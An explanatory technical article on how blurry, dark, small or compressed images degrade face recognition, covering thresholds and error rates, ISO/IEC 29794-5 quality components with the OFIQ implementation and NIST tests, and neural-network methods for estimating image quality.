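# Poor-quality images in face recognition: quality checks, image enhancement and training on degraded images

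## How face recognition works and why poor images cause errors

Face recognition software compares face images to determine whether they show the same person. It is used to unlock phones, check travellers against their passports at border gates, and search police mugshots for a suspect. The best systems make very few mistakes on sharp, evenly lit, frontal photographs, but their error rates rise when a photograph is blurry, dark, tiny or heavily compressed, or shows the face from a bad angle.

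Face recognition compares a probe, the new image of the person to be checked, with a reference, an image already on file. In verification (1:1), the system compares the probe with the reference for one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. In identification (1:N), there is no claimed identity, so the system compares the probe with the references of many people, called the gallery, and looks for the closest match.

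### One comparison, step by step

A face detector first finds each face in the picture and draws a box around it. The software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. In a step called alignment, it rotates, scales and crops the picture until these landmarks sit at standard positions. The aligned image is only 112 by 112 pixels in the three open-source matchers that Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) compared in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*. (A matcher is the trained model together with its comparison rule.) A large portrait has more detail than this grid can hold, but the software must stretch a face 20 pixels wide to fill it.

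A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, in these matchers a list of 512 numbers. Training has adjusted the network so that photographs of one person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system declares a match.

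The network outputs 512 numbers whether the image is an unrecognizable blur or a passport photo. The system therefore has no way to return "cannot tell" unless a designer adds one.

### Thresholds and the two errors

A face recognition system can make two kinds of error when it compares two images. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts.

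Suppose that in a small trial, five same-person pairs score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.37, and five different-person pairs score 0.42, 0.31, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.02. The same-person pair at 0.37 scores low because one of its photos is blurry.

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
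| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches. No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because the pair with the blurry photo scores lower than a pair of strangers. Without that photo, any threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 would have classified all the remaining pairs correctly.

Identification has its own versions of the two rates. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is usually the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody. Gallery size strongly affects false positives. At an FMR of one in 100,000, a search of a million references should produce about ten false matches by chance.

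Some searches return a ranked list of candidates without applying a threshold. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests commercial face recognition, a ranked list suits investigations in which a person reviews the top candidates, and a threshold suits automated uses. Without a threshold, a search always returns candidates, even if the person is not in the collection. King (2023), a researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, searched for his own face in a research collection that did not contain him and got ten candidates. Only the low scores indicated that they were wrong, with the best at 0.37 on a scale where a likely match begins at about 0.7.

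### What damages a face image, and where the damage tells

In their survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images*, Li, Flynn and colleagues (2018) trace most poor images to low resolution, blur, compression artefacts and noise, and note that real surveillance pictures can have all four at once. Lighting, pose and occlusion (anything that covers part of the face) also make recognition harder.

| Degradation | Common causes | Where it does harm |
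|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | distant camera, coarse sensor | detector misses the face; landmarks land in the wrong place; embedding lacks fine detail |
| Blur | missed focus, movement, air turbulence | landmarks become vague; embedding loses edges and texture |
| Noise | dim light | embedding |
| Compression | low-bit-rate video or photo settings | embedding, as block patterns replace skin and eye detail |
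| Bad lighting | under- or overexposure, glare | detector misses dark faces; embedding |
| Pose | camera above head height, person looking away | alignment cannot recover hidden features; embedding |
| Occlusion | sunglasses, masks, scarves | landmarks disappear; embedding |

The early steps fail more often in practice than in laboratory tests. Li and colleagues report that good detectors work well on faces larger than about 20 by 20 pixels. However, developers train most landmark finders on clear images, so these tools are likely to fail on poor ones. A two-pixel error that would be trivial on a portrait is serious on a face 16 pixels wide. Bhatta and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment avoided this problem because they supplied faces that were already aligned. A detector may also discard a very small face unless an operator marks it by hand.

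A detector can correctly find a face in an image that holds too little information to show whose face it is. The pipeline then processes the image as usual, so the failure is easy to miss.

Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) tested three deep networks on degraded images in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* They searched for 3,143 probe images in a gallery of 4,249 people, degrading the probes but leaving the gallery images clean. The best network ranked the right person first for 77.1% of undegraded probes. With the heaviest noise, accuracy dropped below 6%, although people could still recognise the faces easily. Blur also reduced accuracy steeply. A black bar over the eyes and eyebrows reduced the best network's accuracy to 6.8%, while a simulated scarf reduced it to 52.5%. Colour changes had little effect.

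Those networks are long obsolete, and a modern matcher would do far better on the same photos, but covered eyes still cause errors. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that sunglasses hurt newer matchers about as much as noticeable blur did, even though a photo with sunglasses may look fine to a person. Combining sunglasses with blur or low resolution nearly doubled the shift in same-person scores compared with one defect alone.

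### Why poor images cause false non-matches

Damage to the probe image lowers its similarity score against the same person's reference image. In one demonstration by Karahan and colleagues, a face scored 0.79 against a clean photo of the same person, and progressively stronger noise lowered the score to 0.22.

Scores between images of different people have much less room to fall. Bhatta and colleagues blurred and shrank probes from MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style photographs, and plotted each probe's highest score for the right person and its highest score for anyone else. As quality fell, the same-person scores dropped while the different-person scores hardly changed. Once the two sets of scores overlap, a stranger can outrank the right person. When probes were reduced from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, one matcher ranked the wrong person first for more than 10% of women,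 although all of them were in the gallery. Two of the three matchers were trained with methods designed to account for image quality, and they showed the same pattern.

A threshold chosen on good photos works badly on poor ones. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of 0.495, which accepted nearly all enrolled people and rejected nearly all others. When they reduced the probe images to 14 by 14 pixels, leaving about five pixels between the pupils, the same threshold accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled people. The best threshold for these tiny images was between about 0.30 and 0.33, but it still misjudged roughly three in ten or more of both enrolled and unenrolled people. Lowering the threshold recovers some true matches but cannot restore the information missing from the image.

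These figures come from clean mugshots that the researchers degraded artificially, and the 2026 experiment covered only Black men. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that shrunken good photos were a poor substitute for faces captured at low resolution. The direction of the effect is well established, but the exact percentages are specific to the test images.

### Why poor images can also cause false matches

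When a single poor probe image is compared with good reference images at a fixed threshold, it usually resembles nobody and so matches nobody. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in galleries of 167. False positives peaked near the original quality and declined as damage increased, and the highest false negative rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions, and could produce many false positives. The galleries were tiny, and each same-person pair consisted of a generated face and an edited copy of it, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to those in a police search of millions of images.

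Two poor images can have similar embeddings even when they show different people. In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found that as images get worse, their embeddings gather in one place rather than scattering towards the borders between identities. The researchers took 10,000 faces, corrupted a tenth of them with blur, shrinking, rotation or occlusion, and ran a clustering program on the embeddings without identity labels. One group was more than a hundred times larger than any other, and it contained unrecognisable faces of every sort, including both blurred and covered ones. Naturally poor faces from a detection dataset also clustered together.

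Ruined photos of two strangers land close together, so their similarity is high and the system may declare a match. A ruined photo and a good photo of the same person lie far apart, so the system rejects the match. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) had already described both errors. In its tests, the similarity between degraded images of different people approached 1.0, the score of a perfect match. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) later found that many hard-to-recognise faces in a very low-resolution dataset also lay close to the unrecognisable group.

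Deng and colleagues conjecture that the cluster forms because the network is trained to make very fine distinctions among recognisable faces, which leaves heavily damaged images entirely outside the range it learned. When they made the system refuse to match any pair in which either image lay too close to the cluster's centre, the FNMR on a hard benchmark of celebrity photos and video frames fell from 45.4% to 18.9% at an FMR of one in 100,000. Refusing matches cannot by itself turn a missed match into a correct one, so the gain must have come from a lower threshold. With the worst false matches removed, the threshold could drop without raising the FMR, and more genuine pairs cleared it.

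A single poor image can resemble too many people. Grother (2022), in *Face Image Quality Standardization*, gives the example of a background face of 32 by 24 pixels that produced high similarity scores against other people's photos when enlarged for a typical network. He adds that glare on skin may cause false matches, while underexposure tends to cause missed detections and false non-matches.

Poor images only partly explain false matches, since two excellent photos of sisters can also match. A single image cannot show whether the gallery contains a lookalike. NIST therefore wants quality measures to predict false non-matches and considers predicting false matches "less feasible" (quoted in Wayman, 2021).

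### When another photo is possible

An operator's options for dealing with a poor image depend on whether the person is still there. At a border gate, a phone's lock screen or an enrolment desk (where staff or a machine capture the reference image), the system can ask for another attempt, with the head straight or the sunglasses off, which takes only a few seconds. Retries are most worthwhile at enrolment, because a bad reference spoils every later comparison with that person and is harder to replace once they have left the desk.

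Investigators cannot retake a poor surveillance image, so they have only the frames the camera recorded. The camera often hangs above head height and far from its subject, who may not know it is there. Rejecting the image may mean abandoning a lead, but searching with it may put a stranger at the top of the list of possible matches.

Three safeguards act at different points in the process. A quality gate rejects an image when a measure of its quality falls below a threshold. This measure can be an overall quality score, which predicts how useful the image will be to a matcher, or a measure for one named defect. Enhancement processes the captured image before comparison, for instance by sharpening or enlarging it, but may alter the face. In degradation augmentation, engineers train the matcher on artificially blurred, shrunken or compressed images so that it handles real poor-quality images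 better.

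## Checking an image for named defects

One way to assess a face image is to check it for specific defects, such as closed eyes, a turned head or blur. Software measures each defect separately and reports a value for it, called a quality component. Unlike a single overall score, these values show people what to fix. For example, if the head pose value is low, a passport clerk can ask the applicant to face the camera.

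A server often assesses the photo after the session, so a retake requires another visit hours or days later, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), the international standard for these checks.

### Character, fidelity and utility

The ISO/IEC 29794 series of standards, which includes Part 5, distinguishes three aspects of quality (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021, *NIST FRVT Quality Assessment*). Character is the quality that comes from the source itself, here the person's face. Fidelity is how closely the image resembles that source. Utility is how much the image helps a system to recognise the person.

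An injury or a skin condition can reduce character however good the camera is, while blur and heavy compression reduce fidelity. Utility depends on both but does not match either exactly. A sharp photo of someone in dark glasses has high fidelity but limited utility. A slightly blurred portrait has lower fidelity but may lose little utility, because many matchers work on small images, as Germany's federal information security office pointed out (BSI, 2022).

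### What ISO/IEC 29794-5 covers

The 2025 standard replaced a technical report from 2010. It sets requirements for software that measures how far a photo departs from a "canonical" face image, which is centred and frontal, with a neutral expression, open eyes and nothing covering the face. It has three use cases, which eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a set of answers from the agency that runs the EU's large border and policing databases, explains:

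1. **Photos for identity documents.** The image may stay in a passport for ten years, and human examiners must be able to use it too.
2. **Enrolment in a system.** The image becomes a reference, now or later.
3. **Probes for an instant response.** The system compares a live image with an existing reference, as at a border gate.

The standard groups its component measures under 21 headings. Nine concern the capture: background uniformity, illumination uniformity, the average and spread of brightness, underexposure, overexposure, dynamic range, sharpness, compression artefacts and natural colour. The other twelve concern the person and the framing: a single face, open eyes, a closed mouth, visible eyes, an uncovered mouth, an uncovered face, the distance between the eyes, head size, cropping, head pose, neutral expression and the absence of a head covering. Some headings produce several values;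 head pose, for example, has three angles.

The whole image also gets a unified quality score, but how well this score predicts recognition errors is disputed. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, a US Department of Homeland Security study described the score's usefulness for the department as "extremely limited".

The standard has an open-source reference implementation called OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), which BSI funded and first released in November 2024. Other software can conform to the standard too. Because results can differ slightly between computers, the conformance test allows a component value to differ from its target by up to one point.

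The table shows how several components work. The descriptions come from Merkle's *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (2025), NIST's test documents and *VFace ISO Quality Measures*, in which the vendor Veridium describes its own implementation.

| Component | Raw measurement | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Illumination uniformity | overlap between the brightness histograms of the left and right sides of the face | move the lamp, or turn away from the window |
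| Background uniformity | average change in brightness between neighbouring parts of the background | use a plain wall |
| Face occlusion | share of the face region that nothing covers | move hair or a scarf aside |
| Inter-eye distance | pixels between the centres of the eyes | move closer to the camera |
| Compression artefacts | a neural network's estimate of the difference from the uncompressed image | save the file at a higher quality setting |

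According to its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2024) applies to one image at a time. Software can score each frame of a video separately, but the standard has no measure for the sequence as a whole. It also does not cover 3D captures. An annex lists requirements for a good portrait that the standard has no measure for, including motion blur, gaze direction, shoulder position, lens distortion and camera-to-subject distance. The use cases mainly involve people who have consented to capture or whose capture is authorised, so the standard was not designed with surveillance footage in mind.

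The standard also does not define thresholds for rejecting images, so operators who want to reject them must choose their own. eu-LISA refers users to a planned technical report, ISO/IEC 25722, for recommended values.

### From a raw measurement to a score

The software measures each component in its own unit, such as degrees, pixels or bits, then converts the result to a value from 0 to 100, where higher is better. This is why some of the standard's names are odd, such as "over-exposure prevention", where a high value means that the defect is absent. OFIQ users can change the conversions, which its manual, *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)*, covers in a section on configuration. The simple conversions below illustrate the principle.

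**Dynamic range** is the spread of grey levels in the face. The software converts the pixels to 256 levels of brightness, counts how many pixels fall at each level and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels at level *i*. If every pixel is the same grey, the entropy is 0 bits. The maximum is 8 bits, when the pixels are spread evenly over all 256 levels, so multiplying by 12.5 gives a scale from 0 to 100. A washed-out face whose pixels are spread evenly over only 16 levels has an entropy of 4 bits and scores 50. With an even spread over 64 levels, the entropy is 6 bits and the score is 75.

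Entropy depends only on how many pixels have each grey level, so shuffling the pixels until no face remained would not change it. An image that uses only the 64 darkest levels can get the same score as one that uses 64 levels in the middle, so the software has to measure exposure separately. Random noise can raise the score because it spreads the pixels over more levels.

**Head pose** consists of three angles. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, pitch is a nod up or down, and roll is a tilt towards a shoulder. OFIQ estimates them with a neural network. Suppose a designer converts each angle θ like this:

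score = 100 × cos²θ

A frontal face scores 100, a turn of 10 degrees scores 97, 30 degrees scores 75 and 45 degrees scores 50. The score changes little near the front, so a small error in the estimated angle barely affects a near-frontal photo. Errors matter much more at 30 degrees, where an estimate 11 degrees too high lowers the score to 57 and one 11 degrees too low raises it to 89.

For the **eyes open** check, the software measures the widest gap between the lids of each eye. It takes the smaller of the two gaps, so that one closed eye is enough to fail, and divides it by the distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes, so that the result doesn't depend on the image's size. For example, a gap of 9 pixels and a distance of 150 pixels give 0.06.

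A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, can convert such a ratio to a score. Tams (2023) lists one for OFIQ's exposure measure. With raw value *x*, midpoint *m* and width *w*, it is:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/w))

If the curve has a midpoint of 0.02 and a width of 0.01, the eyes in the example score 98. A ratio of 0.03 scores 73 and a ratio of 0.02 scores 50. So the score rises sharply from nearly closed to open eyes, but changes little from open to very wide open.

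OFIQ measures **sharpness** with three filters that respond to rapid changes in brightness, because a blurred edge changes only gradually from dark to light. The Sobel filter measures how steeply brightness changes, and the Laplace filter measures how abruptly that slope changes. The third filter measures the difference between the image and a smoothed copy. This difference is small when the image was already smooth.

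OFIQ passes the results to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on whether the face is sharp. Its developers trained the forest on both artificial and real blur. One user asked eu-LISA whether wrinkles would make photos of older people seem sharper than photos of people with smooth skin. The agency replied that the measure uses more than the Laplace filter, but that doesn't rule out the effect.

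### How NIST tests defect detectors

NIST runs a continuing evaluation called Specific Image Defect Detection. Developers submit software, and NIST tests it on photographs that the developers cannot see and for which NIST has reference answers. For some images NIST knows the camera's angle to the subject, and for others its staff measure the face by hand. NIST also adds known amounts of blur or bad exposure to good photos.

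The first results appeared in September 2023, when Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, reported on seven submissions. By August 2025 there were 46, and Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) updated the figures in a draft supplement under the same title. The table gives the average error of the best program on each test and of software that the German company secunet submitted for OFIQ in November 2023. (The eyes-open figure comes from a second OFIQ submission that month.)

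| Measure | Images | Best program | OFIQ submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 12,000 | 0.9° | 1.4° |
| Yaw, camera moved to the side | 6,267 | 5.0° | 11.4° |
| Yaw, person turned their head | 11,338 | 9.6° | 11.3° |
| Yaw, angle found by fitting a 3D head model | 288 | 2.4° | 4.0° |
| Eyes open (ratio) | 107 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inter-eye distance, smaller images | 40 | 2.8 pixels | 3.0 pixels |
| Inter-eye distance, larger images | 39 | 8.0 pixels | 9.8 pixels |

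Roll is easy to measure, and 30 of the 39 programs were off by less than 2 degrees on average. Yaw is harder, and the programs' ranking depends heavily on the images. The program with the lowest error on the third yaw test, 2.4 degrees, had an average error of 21.0 degrees on the first.

Much of that variation comes from face detection. The first test includes steep side views in which many programs find no face, and NIST counts each of these failures as an error of 45 degrees. Merkle likewise attributes much of OFIQ's uneven performance on pose to face detection. The averages may therefore overstate the error for a passport office, where nearly everyone faces the camera and a missed profile view would lead to a retake anyway.

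Error figures from NIST's 2023 report and its 2025 supplement are not comparable because the two summarize errors differently. The 2023 report gives the median, which was 2.9 degrees for an early OFIQ submission on the first yaw test. The supplement gives the mean and includes the penalty for missed faces, and the same program's error there is 41.2 degrees. The program was accurate when it found a face but evidently seldom found one.

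An error of 0.01 for open eyes is about a tenth of the range of true ratios in the test, which run from 0 to about 0.1. With the sigmoid above, that error would change the score of wide-open eyes by about one point, but could move a half-closed eye from 73 to 50. With a threshold between those two scores, some photos would pass while nearly identical ones failed.

When a person's head is turned, their eyes appear closer together in the image. NIST expects the software to report the distance between the eyes as it would appear from the front, and suggests dividing the apparent distance by the cosine of the yaw angle. At 60 degrees, the apparent distance is half the true one. Software that skipped this correction would wrongly prompt the person to move closer when they needed to turn their head.

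Some of the evidence is limited. OFIQ came first of 20 programs at detecting covered faces, but that test has only 30 images. It came fifth of 34 on sharpness when NIST was testing only with artificial blur. In May 2025, NIST added photos blurred by air turbulence. In OFIQ's own tests on real blur, Merkle describes its accuracy as high but not very high. NIST's reference answers can also be wrong. In 2024, it found a systematic error in one set of pitch angles and raised them all by 10 degrees.

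### Real defects that do little harm

These tests measure how well software finds a defect, not whether the defect causes recognition errors. The standard's list of components does not establish that either, because its drafters chose measures for which an earlier standard on face photos, ISO/IEC 39794-5, already gave guidance. That earlier standard describes a good passport portrait, which has to serve human examiners as well as face-matching software.

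Some named defects may have little effect on face recognition. Patterned wallpaper makes the background of a passport photo non-uniform, which is a defect, but alignment crops most of the wallpaper away. Colour changes also had little effect on recognition in the tests by Karahan and colleagues, although unnatural colour is one of the standard's components.

OFIQ's occlusion component measures how much of the face is covered, so it cannot fully separate harmful occlusion from harmless occlusion. It counts opaque spectacle frames, dark lenses and strong reflections on lenses as occlusion, but not clear lenses or beards. Dark lenses do more harm than thin frames because they hide the eyes, which matchers rely on heavily.

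Stratmann (2022), presenting the plans for OFIQ, warned that some components might take a long time to control without improving overall quality much. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* describes another test for components that might affect recognition, in which the developers discarded the images with the lowest values and checked how far the error rates of several matchers fell. An operator can run the same test with its own matcher before it starts rejecting images based on any component.

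A component can also respond to something other than the defect it is named after. eu-LISA acknowledges that the exposure measures vary between demographic groups. The developers are working on replacement measures for OFIQ 2.0, which they plan to finish by the end of 2027.

### Many checks reject more people than one

Suppose each check wrongly rejects a small share *r* of perfectly usable photos. If the checks make their mistakes independently, a photo passes all *k* of them with probability (1 − r)^k, so the share that fails at least one is:

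total rejected = 1 − (1 − r)^k

Yang and colleagues list 17 measures that the standard requires for a passport reference photo. If a photo must pass all 17, and each wrongly rejects 2% of usable photos independently of the others, about 29% of usable photos will be rejected (1 − 0.98¹⁷).

| Usable photos rejected by each check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 17 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
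| 2% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 58% |

A dim photo may fail the checks for underexposure, average brightness and dynamic range all at once. Because real checks overlap like this, the total rejection rate is usually lower than it would be if they were independent. If 17 checks each reject 2% of photos, the total could be anywhere from 2%, if they all reject the same photos, to 34%, if no two reject the same one. An operator therefore has to measure the combined rate on its own photos.

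If 17 independent checks are to reject no more than 5% of usable photos in total, each can reject only about 0.3%. Thresholds that lenient would miss many real defects. An operator can avoid much of this problem by rejecting photos only for the few defects that have been shown to make its matcher less accurate, and using the other checks to advise the person being photographed or the photographer.

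## Estimating one quality score with a neural network

A photo may have several slight defects, and checks for individual defects do not measure their combined effect on a matcher. A learned quality score estimates that effect as one number. Researchers observe how a matcher behaves on many images, then use the results to predict how reliable comparisons using a given image will be, from that image alone.

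A quality score describes one image, but recognition errors arise when two images are compared. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Face Image Quality Assessment*, call this the "quality paradox", because the software has to predict the outcome of comparisons with images it has not seen. Two photos that show someone in left profile may match each other well but match the person's passport photo badly, so no single score is right for both cases. Designers therefore need a substitute for the missing second image. Some use a good photo of the same person or many photos of other people, while others use only the image itself and alter it slightly to see how much its embedding changes.

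### Similarity to a good photo

Hernandez-Ortega, Galbally and colleagues (2020), in *Biometric Quality*, built a quality estimator called FaceQnet on one assumption. If one photo of a person is perfect, a low similarity between it and a second photo must be due to the second photo. They used this idea to label training images automatically:

1. They took web photos of 300 celebrities. Software graded each photo against passport-photo rules on blur, lighting, head pose, shadows, glasses and hats.
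2. The best-graded photo of each person became the reference.
3. Three matchers measured the distance between the reference's embedding and the embedding of every other photo of that person.
4. The researchers rescaled each matcher's distances to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, converted them to similarities and averaged the three results.

The conversion for a rescaled distance *d* is:

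s = 1 / (1 + e^d)

A photo at the average distance from the reference gets 0.5. A photo one standard deviation closer gets 0.73, and a photo two standard deviations further away gets 0.12.

The researchers then took an existing face recognition network and replaced its last layer with two new ones, which reduce 2,048 numbers to 32 and then to a single score. They trained only the new layers. Once trained, FaceQnet scores an image in one pass, without a reference photo.

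NIST tested the first version of FaceQnet, whose labels came from a single matcher, alongside seven other programs. It did reasonably well when the test paired portraits with webcam pictures. On press-style photos of widely varying quality, it did worse than all the others because it gave nearly all poor images a score close to 0, which makes the score useless for choosing the best frame from a bad video. The second version used three matchers for the labels and added a layer to reduce overfitting. Its scores are more widely spread, which the developers say partly fixes the problem.

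Using more matchers does not fix every problem with the labels. Photos of the same celebrity may be 20 years apart, so a sharp, well-lit picture can get a low label because the face has aged. Any defect in the reference photo also lowers the labels of all the photos compared with it.

A method called PCNet avoids choosing a reference. It trains on pairs of photos of the same person, with this loss:

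loss = (min(q₁, q₂) − s)²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the predicted quality scores and *s* is the similarity between the photos. Training pushes the lower score towards *s*, so a bad match reduces only the score of the photo with the lower predicted quality.

### Stability of the embedding

SER-FIQ, which Terhörst and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no quality labels at all. It relies on dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal values. Engineers normally use dropout only during training. SER-FIQ keeps it on, computes the embedding of the same image many times with different values switched off, and measures how much the results vary. With *m* passes, embeddings x₁ to xₘ and Euclidean distance *d*, the score is:

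quality = 2 / (1 + e^D), where D = (2 / m²) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers every pair of embeddings once. Three passes give three pairs, so the sum is multiplied by 2/9:

| Image | Distances between the three embeddings | Sum | D | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The distances between three embeddings of length 1 are limited, so the formula cannot give them a score below 0.48. The poor image's score may therefore look fairly good, but it is meaningful only in comparison with other images' scores.

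The usual setting is 100 passes, which gives 4,950 pairs. In *FROQ*, Babnik, Jain and colleagues (2025) timed SER-FIQ at 118 milliseconds per image on a PC with a graphics card, or about eight images a second. That is fast enough for passport applications but too slow to score every frame from a video camera.

SER-FIQ also needs a network with a suitable dropout layer, which not every matcher has. More fundamentally, a stable embedding can still be wrong. If an image's embedding fell in Deng and colleagues' cluster of unrecognisable faces on every pass, the image could get a good score.

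### Length of the embedding

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, which leaves the length free to carry other information. MagFace, a method for training matchers, uses it for quality. During training, it adds a penalty that depends on the embedding's length *a* and an upper bound *u*:

penalty = 1/a + a/u²

With an upper bound of 110, the penalty is 0.052 for a length of 20 but only 0.018 for a length of 100, so training favours long embeddings. However, MagFace also requires longer embeddings to lie closer to the person's typical embedding. The network can achieve this only for faces that are easy to recognise, so these get long embeddings while those of poor images stay short.

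Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst (2026), in *Learning to Attract and Repel*, convert the length to a score between 0 and 1 by using a lower bound *l* as well:

quality = (a − l) / (u − l)

They set the bounds at 10 and 110 and treat any length outside them as equal to the nearest bound. A length of 85 then scores 0.75 and a length of 35 scores 0.25.

If the operator's matcher is itself a MagFace model, the score takes almost no extra computation because the matcher already produces the embedding. Run as a separate program, MagFace took 8 milliseconds per image in Babnik and colleagues' test.

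The main weakness is that embedding length can change for reasons unrelated to identity. Belabbaci and colleagues warn that blur, occlusion or lighting can lengthen an embedding, giving a high score to a face that nobody could identify. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding length with three learned quality scores, using AdaFace, another matcher whose training takes length into account. Length and quality scores rose together among low-scoring images, but among higher-scoring images, longer embeddings tended to have lower quality scores.

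### Separation from other people

A photo may be fairly similar to other photos of the same person and still cause recognition errors if it is almost as similar to a stranger's. Two methods, CR-FIQA and SDD-FIQA, include strangers in the calculation.

CR-FIQA takes its signal from the training of a matcher. During training, the network keeps a class centre for each person, a vector that represents that person's typical embedding. For each training image, CR-FIQA calculates a certainty ratio:

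certainty ratio = own / (rival + 1 + ε)

"Own" is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the right person's centre, and "rival" is its similarity to the nearest centre of anyone else. Adding 1 and a tiny number ε keeps the denominator above zero, because a cosine can be as low as −1. The ratio is 0.73 for an image with an own similarity of 0.8 and a rival similarity of 0.1, and 0.31 for an image with similarities of 0.4 and 0.3.

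A traveller at a border gate has no class centre, because the training set did not include them. The network therefore learns to predict the ratio from the image alone. Scoring takes one pass and about 9 milliseconds, but developers first have to train a network with a special loss function. The ratio also depends on who else is in the training set, so someone with a lookalike there gets lower ratios than someone without one, even if their photos are equally good.

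SDD-FIQA creates its labels from two sets of similarity scores for each training image, one against photos of the same person and one against photos of other people. The label is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. For sets of equal size, this means sorting both from high to low and averaging the differences between scores in the same position:

| Image | Same-person scores | Different-person scores | Differences | Label |
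|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poor | 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |

A network then learns to predict the label from the image. In Babnik and colleagues' test, the network took 5 milliseconds per image, since the slow comparisons happen only once, before training. SDD-FIQA picks the comparison photos at random, so its labels depend partly on chance. A good photo gets too low a label if the other photos of that person happen to be bad.

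### Altered copies, gradients and inner layers

**DifFIQA** tests whether an image keeps its identity when a diffusion model alters it. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. DifFIQA adds noise to the face, uses the model to reconstruct it, and compares the matcher's embeddings of the altered copies with the embedding of the original. In simplified form, with *e* for the embedding, *x* for the original and x′ for an altered copy:

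quality = average of cos(e(x), e(x′))

The embedding of a clear face changes little after reconstruction, but a poor-quality image gives the diffusion model less information, so the reconstruction may differ more from the original. Because generating images is slow, the developers also trained an ordinary network, DifFIQA(R), to predict the score in one pass. Their later version, eDifFIQA, refines the labels before training and takes 10 milliseconds. The fast versions inherit any mistakes in the labels. If the diffusion model reconstructs some kinds of face badly, for example, good photos of those faces could get low scores.

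FaceQAN, from the same research group, replaces random noise with noise designed to disturb the embedding. It needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the matcher and took 352 milliseconds, making it the slowest of the 11 methods that Babnik and colleagues timed.

**GraFIQs** measures how unusual an image looks to the matcher. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the signals that passed through them in training. Kolf, Damer and Boutros (2024), in *GraFIQs*, compare these stored values with those produced by the new image. In simplified form, the mismatch is:

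mismatch = Σ [(mean of image − stored mean)² + (variance of image − stored variance)²]

The software then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which measures how strongly the mismatch would change with the network's weights. A large gradient means low quality. The method needs no training, but the forward and backward passes together took 56 milliseconds, and the operator needs full access to the matcher's internals. An image can also be unusual without being hard to recognise.

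**FROQ** reads quality from the matcher's inner layers during a normal recognition pass. Its score is the average strength of the signals in a few selected layers:

quality = (1 / K) × Σ ‖zₖ‖

Here zₖ is the output of selected layer *k*, written as a single vector, ‖zₖ‖ is the magnitude of that vector, and K is the number of selected layers. The reasoning is that a network trained mostly on decent photos responds more strongly to decent photos.

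Babnik and colleagues chose the layers using 500 calibration images, a third of them artificially degraded. They gave each image a provisional quality label by flipping it, adding slight noise and covering one small square at a time, then measuring how little the embedding changed. They then searched for the four or five layers whose signal strength ranked the images in the order closest to that of the labels.

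Calibration takes less than five minutes, and scoring takes 11 milliseconds. An operator has to repeat the calibration for each new matcher. Leaving the degraded images out of calibration reduced FROQ's benefit in the researchers' main test by about a third.

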